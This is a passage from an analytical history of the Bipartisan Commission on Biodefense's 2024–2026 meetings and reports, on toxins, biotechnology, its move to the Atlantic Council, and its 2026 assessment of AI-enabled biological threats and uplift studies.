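In July 2024, after the Blueprint, the Commission discussed indoor air, one of the Blueprint's six highlighted subjects, on which it had already written a recommendation. On 8 October it discussed influenza, including the defense of food and agriculture, the need for better tests, and what people on the front line required. On 5 December it met in New York to discuss climate change, migration and shifting patterns of disease. The Blueprint's conclusion had named climate change and immigration as subjects the Commission still needed to study, so this meeting could come before the recommendations.

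The meeting on 8 May 2025 was about "astrobiodefense," the Commission's word for defense against biological threats connected with space travel, such as microbes that a spacecraft might carry between Earth and another planet. The speakers listed in the Atlantic Council's *Astrobiodefense* (2025) included NASA's chief medical officer, its current planetary protection officer and a former one. The Commission had already recommended a planetary biodefense board in 2024, though space is an odd priority for a group that thought the country unready for ordinary outbreaks. Executive director Asha George opened the day with the first "State of National Biodefense" address, which lasted over an hour.

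On 22 July the Commission examined how the new Trump administration's reorganization of departments and agencies was affecting biodefense. The administration's priorities were one of the four topics in the Commission's *Biodefense in Crisis* (2025), but none of the 14 listed speakers worked for the administration. Three ran state or city agencies, two were former federal officials, and most of the others came from universities, companies and associations. The Commission could learn much more from them about the effects of the changes than about the reasons for them.

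### The move to the Atlantic Council

The Atlantic Council (2025), a Washington think tank concerned mainly with foreign policy, announced on 25 September that the Commission would join its Scowcroft Center for Strategy and Security. Donna Shalala, who by then co-chaired the Commission with Tom Ridge, said the Atlantic Council's global network would help the Commission expand its work abroad. Neither organization said why the Commission left the Hudson Institute. Open Philanthropy remained a funder, along with other donors that the announcement did not name.

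The membership was changing too. Anna Eshoo, a former congresswoman whose California district included part of Silicon Valley, had joined two weeks earlier. The Atlantic Council announced in February 2026 that Raj Panjabi, until then an ex officio member, would become a commissioner. By May there were ten commissioners, including Ken Wainstein, who had left and come back.

The first meeting at the new headquarters, on 9 December 2025, was about supply chains and stockpiles. According to the agenda, the Atlantic Council's *Twisted sisters* (2025), the opening panel had one speaker, an Atlantic Council vice president, who explained the benefits of the move. Former officials then discussed US dependence on China for medical supplies and how allies might provide other sources. The next panel covered protective equipment, including the difficulty of keeping American manufacturers in business.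 Finally, state and local specialists described the problems of storing countermeasures and distributing them in a crisis.

The subject, supply chains, reflected the change of host because it is partly a question of foreign policy. The change had less effect on the choice of speakers. Edward You, who discussed China, had twice addressed the Panel as an FBI agent. One of the ten speakers was a serving federal official, the head of a CDC laboratory that studies protective equipment.

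### Toxins, from the meeting to the report

On 26 February 2026 the Commission held a public meeting on toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. Toxins can kill in tiny doses but do not spread from person to person, and some, such as ricin from castor beans, are fairly easy to make. On 14 February, five European governments had announced that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was killed with epibatidine, a toxin from a South American frog.

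The agenda, the Atlantic Council's *Pick your poison* (2026), lists nine speakers on three panels. The first panel dealt with the range of threats, from bad food to assassination and war. The second covered the detection of toxins, the diagnosis of patients and forensic work, and the third covered the food supply. The Commission published its report on 28 May. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Promote the Antidote* (2026) contains eight recommendations, which match the panels unevenly:

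| Recommendation | Nearest panel | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Give toxins more attention in intelligence work | Range of threats | Broad |
| Find out what became of old toxin weapons | Range of threats | Broad |
| Watch for toxins in food and animal feed | Food supply | Close |
| Improve diagnosis in hospitals | Detection, diagnosis and forensics | Close |
| Develop treatments | None | None |
| Distinguish natural from deliberate poisoning | Detection, diagnosis and forensics | Close |
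| Set stricter criminal penalties | None | None |
| Strengthen checks under the chemical weapons treaty | None | One relevant speaker |

The food recommendation has the clearest connection. The Commission found that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had only five inspectors able to check whether food facilities were protected against deliberate contamination, and that it inspected almost no facilities abroad. The Commission recommended adding inspectors and restoring the agency's preparedness division to at least its 2024 staffing level. Jennifer van de Ligt, one of the two speakers on the food panel, had been the FDA's senior adviser on deliberate contamination.

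The panel on diagnosis included two medical toxicologists and a laboratory director from the CDC. The Commission said that one network of laboratories identifies ricin as a biological agent, while another looks for a chemical marker of it in patients, and hospitals have no guidelines on which to call. In its forensic recommendation, the Commission called for a national database of the fatty acid signatures in ricin samples, which can show whether someone used a crude kitchen recipe or a more sophisticated process.

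The treaty recommendation is a partial match. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of any toxin as a weapon, but only ricin and saxitoxin are on the lists that trigger declarations and inspections. The Commission proposed adding eight more, including epibatidine. It conceded that a fixed list will always miss something, because experts had left epibatidine off their own list of the most worrying toxins. Marc-Michael Blum, a former head of the laboratory at the organization that enforces the treaty, spoke in February, but on a panel about detection.

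The report is weakest on criminal law, which no panel covered. The Commission wanted to make reckless handling of dangerous toxins a crime, even when the person had no plan to use them as weapons. It also wanted the law to state that curiosity and self-education are not legitimate reasons to possess them. Both ideas are arguable, but the Commission also asked the US Sentencing Commission to remove the ten-year maximum for unjustified possession, and only Congress can change a maximum set in a statute. A prosecutor or defense lawyer on one of the panels might have caught this mistake.

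The agenda does not mention AI either, but the Commission raised it several times in the report. It wanted intelligence agencies to watch for the use of AI to design toxins, and it warned that AI would produce new toxins that are not on any treaty list. It claimed that AI makes toxic proteins easier to design, but cited a review article on predicting whether new drugs are toxic, which is a different problem. Elsewhere it cited better evidence, a 2025 paper in *Science* by Bruce Wittmann and colleagues on protecting DNA synthesis screening against AI tools that design proteins.

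The Commission does not mention the February meeting in the report, even in the methods section, but the link between the two is about as strong as an inferred one can be. They covered the same subject three months apart, and the report thanks all nine speakers in an alphabetical list of about 60 names that also includes Paracelsus and Rachel Carson. The Commission tied every recommendation to an earlier one, seven to the 2024 Blueprint and the one on penalties to the 2015 edition, so the speakers probably supplied detail for positions it already held.

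### The Michigan meeting on biotechnology

On 10 April 2026 the Commission met at the University of Michigan to discuss new biotechnology for defense against disease. Diana DeGette, who had opened the September 2020 meeting, was the only speaker in the first session, which covered public health preparedness and developing countermeasures. The head of the FBI's Detroit office, Michigan's chief medical executive and the state veterinarian then discussed the threats.

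The afternoon was about developing and selling products. The Atlantic Council's agenda, *Game changers* (2026), lists the third panel's subjects as federal investment, the regulation of countermeasures, and partnerships between government and companies. One of the panel's speakers, Peter Marks, had run the FDA center that approves vaccines and now worked for the drug company Eli Lilly.

The last panel had executives from Emergent BioSolutions, Ambient Biosciences and the animal-health company Zoetis, along with the president of Michigan's bioscience trade association. The Commission asked them to discuss their successes and difficulties, and where government help could allow their industry to do more. Six of the day's eleven speakers came from companies, a consultancy or the trade association.

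## The June 2026 meeting on AI and what followed

The Commission's next public meeting, "Pandora's Prompt: AI and the Biological Threat", took place on 4 June 2026. The Commission spent the whole day on AI, which had been the subject of one of the 36 recommendations in the 2024 Blueprint. It wanted to know how AI models might speed up the development of biological weapons and how they were changing the threat from governments, terrorist groups and lone attackers. It also asked how to stop weapons development before anyone used a weapon.

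The Atlantic Council hosted the meeting at its headquarters and did not livestream it but promised a recording later. The public record consists mainly of the agenda, the Atlantic Council's *Pandora's prompt* (2026), and a brief that the Commission published in July. These documents include the Commission's questions and conclusions but not the speakers' answers.

### Four panels

The agenda lists eleven speakers and notes that more would follow. The two on the first panel, "Prompt to pathogen", were Richard Johnson, who leads OpenAI's work on national security risks, and Justin Taylor, who works on Anthropic's safeguards against chemical, biological and similar weapons. The Commission asked them where AI systems might help someone turn a malicious intention into a weapon, and what safety tests had found. It also asked how the companies' guardrails work, when the government gets involved,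 and how the companies handle information that is dangerous to publish. According to the agenda, "model evaluators" would speak as well as developers, but both of the panel's listed speakers worked for developers. They probably knew more than almost anyone about their companies' unpublished tests, but they also had an interest in how the results looked.

The second panel dealt with the people who might use such weapons, from states to "lone wolves", and how AI changes their calculations. The speakers were:

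- Kevin Esvelt, an MIT professor who co-founded SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models for biological risks, and the SecureDNA Foundation, which offers software for DNA synthesis screening
- John Parachini, a defense researcher at the RAND Corporation
- Ryan Ritterson, a former head of research at the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific

Tests of AI models cannot fully answer this panel's question, because a group that could make a biological weapon might still prefer a bomb.

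For the third panel, "Beyond the screen", the Commission assumed that DNA synthesis screening would sometimes fail and asked what else could stop an attacker. It suggested controls on access to powerful AI tools, better protection of laboratories and supply chains, and early-warning systems. The speakers were Allison Berke of RAND, Jake Jordan of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Sarah Carter of the Federation of American Scientists, and Matt McKnight, chief executive of Perimeter Systems.

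The last panel, "The engine room", covered the infrastructure that AI models depend on, such as local hardware, cloud computing and automated research tools. The Commission asked whether the government and outside evaluators could see enough of the biological risks in these systems. The speakers were Lala Qadir, who works on AI policy at Microsoft, and Jonas Sandbrink, who was on the founding technical staff of the UK's AI Security Institute.

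According to the agenda, none of the eleven speakers worked for the US government. This left a gap on the fourth panel, where the only speaker who had worked for a government evaluator had done so in Britain.

### What the Commission claimed in July

On 7 July the Commission made AI the sixteenth technology priority of the Apollo Program. It announced the decision in *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026) and gave its reasons in a short brief, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). At the start of both documents, the Commission says the decision followed the June meeting, but the link is weak. In the brief, it names no speaker and cites the meeting only once, in an endnote to a sentence about American underinvestment in testing AI models. The same endnote cites the 2020 paper by O'Brien and Nelson, which is too old to show anything about the testing of current models.

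The Commission wrote that AI "fundamentally transforms the biological threat landscape". It claimed that large language models can give useful technical guidance throughout the process of engineering a pathogen, and that specialized design tools can produce molecules that have never existed in nature. It gave no source for either claim.

Its main evidence was about uplift, which it defined as the measurable increase in a person's ability to cause biological harm when an AI system helps them. The Commission wrote, again without an endnote, that "controlled uplift trials" had shown that people with modest scientific backgrounds produce much stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they can use a leading AI model.

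The Commission may have had Anthropic's work in mind. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported a small trial in which people wrote such plans. Those who used the model scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. The effect is large, but Anthropic was testing its own product, and someone with a good plan would still be far from having a weapon.

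The rest of the Commission's sentence, "that gap closed across successive model generations in mere months", is hard to interpret. The only gap the Commission has mentioned is between people with AI and people without it, and if that gap had closed, AI would no longer be helping. The Commission presumably meant the gap between novices and experts.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

Later in the brief, the Commission called for standardized benchmarks and for repeatable uplift trials "measured against meaningful baselines". For this it cited the Virology Capabilities Test, which Jasper Götting and colleagues published in April 2025. The test is a reasonable source on benchmarks, but it measures what an AI model knows, not how much the model helps a person, so it is not an uplift trial.

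The test has 322 questions, some with images, about what has gone wrong in a virology experiment and how to fix it. Virologists wrote them to test practical knowledge that is hard to find in textbooks. Expert virologists with internet access averaged about 22 percent on questions matched to their specialties. OpenAI's o3, then the best model, scored about 44 percent and beat 94 percent of the experts.

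Those scores are now out of date. In October, Scharfman and Strahle (2026) wrote in *Biosecurity Strategy* that AI models can outperform experts on tests of laboratory troubleshooting, and linked to SecureBio's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio also helped create the 2025 test. Few people measure these risks, and one of SecureBio's founders had just spoken to the Commission.

### The skeptics and the evidence from 2026

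A month after the brief came out, April Arnold and Al Mauroni argued in *Possible Is Not Plausible* (2026) that people who work on unconventional weapons were paying too much attention to this sort of danger. Mauroni had worked on these weapons at the Pentagon during the anthrax attacks of 2001. Arnold and Mauroni called the debate "so fantastical as to be unserious" and complained that hypothetical AI-enabled weapons dominated the headlines while Russia was using the chemical agent chloropicrin in Ukraine and China's military was rethinking biological warfare.

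Arnold and Mauroni traced the problem to the years after September 2001, when people from other fields drowned out the weapons specialists with untested scenarios. The government had also lost many of the places where technical and policy staff used to meet. In 2013 Congress ended an annual report on countering proliferation, in 2019 the Pentagon closed an advisory committee, and a series of symposiums ended after 2023. They wanted policymakers to use more data on how countries are using these weapons now. Their argument is about priorities, so it could be right even if AI does make biological weapons easier to build.

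The historical record partly supports the skeptics. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point's *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026) concludes that terrorists after September 2001 only experimented with crude weapons of low lethality, although its title also allows for "a dystopian future". An October 2025 article by Glenn Cross and Seth Carus, listed in a bibliography from the Center for Global Security Research (2026), set out to counter alarmist views of a biological arms race between governments.

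But terrorists may have failed because the weapons were so hard to make. If so, their record is a poor guide to a world in which AI supplies some of the missing skill. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report, that abilities once limited to state programs are increasingly available to others, citing AI uplift, cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation among the causes.

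Two trials published in 2026 tested whether AI supplies that skill, with different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio and elsewhere gave novices difficult biology problems to work on at a computer. Those with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by the research group Active Site, describes the other trial, in which 153 novices attempted a series of practical tasks in a real laboratory over the summer of 2025. About 5 percent of those with AI finished the core sequence, compared with about 7 percent of those without it, which is no real difference. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but the trial was too small to rule out chance.

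The most likely explanation is that AI helped with knowledge much more than with manual skill. That is a better answer to the Commission's broad claims than anything in the historical record, but it may not last, because the laboratory participants used models from mid-2025 and current models are much stronger. Such trials need repeating with each new generation of models, as the Commission recommended. That recommendation is better supported than the threat claims that come before it.

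### AI for defense, and six areas of investment

The Commission was just as confident about AI's benefits. It wrote that AI can summarize thousands of studies in seconds and spot unusual patterns of disease in scattered records on people, animals and plants. AI could also speed up the design of medical countermeasures and help show whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate. To get these benefits, the country would need to have access to the best AI systems, well-prepared biological data and people trained in both AI and biology before a crisis began.

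The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense asked for investment in six areas:

- surveillance and forecasting that draws on human, animal, plant and environmental data
- diagnosis, the discovery of countermeasures, and planning for the response
- forensic tools that can trace a pathogen to a laboratory and tell natural sequences from AI-designed ones
- watermarks and similar marks that identify sequences made with AI design tools
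- secure facilities for testing AI models before release, including "red-teaming", in which testers try to get a model to do something harmful
- screening and monitoring of DNA synthesis companies, cloud labs and benchtop machines that make DNA

The June panels covered model testing, early warning, and the points where a digital design becomes physical material. The agenda has no panel on countermeasures, forensics or watermarks, so those proposals more likely came from the Commission's earlier work and the staff's reading. The forensic tools are close to what the Commission wanted in 2021.

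Watermarks look like the weakest of the six. They work only if the developer of a design tool adds them and the user doesn't remove them, and an attacker could choose a tool without them. The Commission acknowledged a related problem, that people can download open models, modify them and run them without any company's oversight.

The brief gives the sixteenth priority no budget, deadline or lead agency, so for now it is closer to a statement of intent than a plan. The 2021 report had at least estimated a total cost, and *The Athena Agenda* had assigned each of the other fifteen priorities to a government body.

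The Commission also relied heavily on OpenAI, which published three of the ten sources in its endnotes. The Commission cited two of them, about OpenAI's Rosalind model for biology, for the claim that such models work "faster and at lower cost than any prior method". A company's announcements of its own products are poor evidence for that. The third, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, has the same date as the June meeting. The Commission cited it when arguing that AI developers need threat information from the government and that agencies need access to advanced commercial models. Both ideas are sensible, but OpenAI would gain customers from the second.

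Ridge and Shalala were more measured in Homeland Security Today's *Biodefense Commission Adds AI as New Technology Priority in Preparedness Effort*. Shalala warned that without deliberate investment and clear policy, AI could help attackers before it helped defenders. Ridge said the federal government was "simply not equipped" to deal with such rapid advances.

### Screening and federal rules

The Commission said that screening DNA orders against databases of known pathogens and toxins was becoming less adequate. As in its toxins report, it cited the *Science* study by Wittmann and colleagues, who found weaknesses in screening software and developed fixes. The Commission did not mention the fixes.

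The Commission also cited an open letter of 3 June 2026, the day before the meeting, titled "In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping". The citation lists Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as the first signatory. The letter supports requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders and keep records. In the brief, the Commission asked only for investment in screening. A general legal requirement would also cover buyers without federal funding, whom the Commission's 2024 proposal left out.

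The Commission's third complaint was that no federal framework required AI developers to evaluate biological risks before releasing a model. This was true in July and still appears true in early December 2026.

Federal policy had become looser since the Blueprint. According to the Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*, which summarizes a *Washington Post* report of 17 August 2026, the administration had revoked a 2023 executive order on AI that called for stronger biological safeguards. It had also cast doubt on a 2024 policy on DNA synthesis screening. President Trump asked for a revised version by August 2025, but a year later no new order had appeared.

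According to the same report, about 30 people worked on biological security at the White House at the end of the Biden administration, and at times under Trump nobody there worked on it full time. The Trump administration also closed the White House pandemic office, then reopened it in spring 2026 after an Ebola outbreak began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The Commission and its critics largely agree on this point, since Arnold and Mauroni also complained about the loss of government expertise.

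The administration was paying attention to AI. OpenAI had held several briefings on biological risks directly with the White House and about half a dozen agencies. The White House was reportedly starting an initiative that involved its cybersecurity office and a senior health official. An official told the *Washington Post* that the administration had been developing policy on AI and biological safety for more than a year. At the Pentagon, a former health official who had led the rapid development of a COVID-19 vaccine was working on ways to use AI against pandemics and biological warfare. The description fits Robert Kadlec, the Panel's founding staff director. None of this work was a response to the Commission's brief.

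### The anthrax anniversary and the Commission's director

The autumn of 2026 was the 25th anniversary of the anthrax letters, which killed five people. One of the letters was addressed to Tom Daschle, a founding member of the Commission. On the Commission's page, the Atlantic Council lists a brief for the anniversary about how the country remains unprepared for such an attack.

Mauroni (2026) was less certain, writing in *Twenty-Five Years After Amerithrax* that the country may be better prepared for bioterrorism but that it is unclear by how much. In November he criticized a *New York Times* article about the country's continuing vulnerability, much of which was about the outdated BioWatch detectors. In *Why Is It So Hard to Talk About Biological Preparedness?*, Mauroni (2026) partly blamed Congress for not funding improvements and added that nobody wanted to shut down a system that might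 one day detect an attack.

In the same post, Mauroni wrote that the 2018 National Biodefense Strategy was not "particularly useful", but that Congress had responded to the Commission's push for it. He thought Congress agreed because a document commits it to no spending. Because Mauroni was a critic, his account is better evidence of the Commission's influence than its own list of achievements, though he did not think the influence was worth much.

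A week later he attacked Asha George, the Commission's longtime director, over her comments in a video for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. She had said that after the cuts in federal public health work, the United States would have no warning of a pandemic like COVID-19 before it arrived. He replied that state epidemiologists would surely notice a new disease once it was spreading in the country, but that does not really answer her point about warning before it arrives.

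In that post, *The Continued Death of Bioexpertise*, Mauroni (2026) called George the Commission's "former executive director". The Atlantic Council's staff page, *Asha M. George*, still listed her as director in August. Emergent BioSolutions (2026), which makes an anthrax vaccine, also listed her as director on 2 September, among the guests on a podcast episode about the letters. If Mauroni is right, George probably left between early September and late November, but the Atlantic Council has not confirmed her departure.
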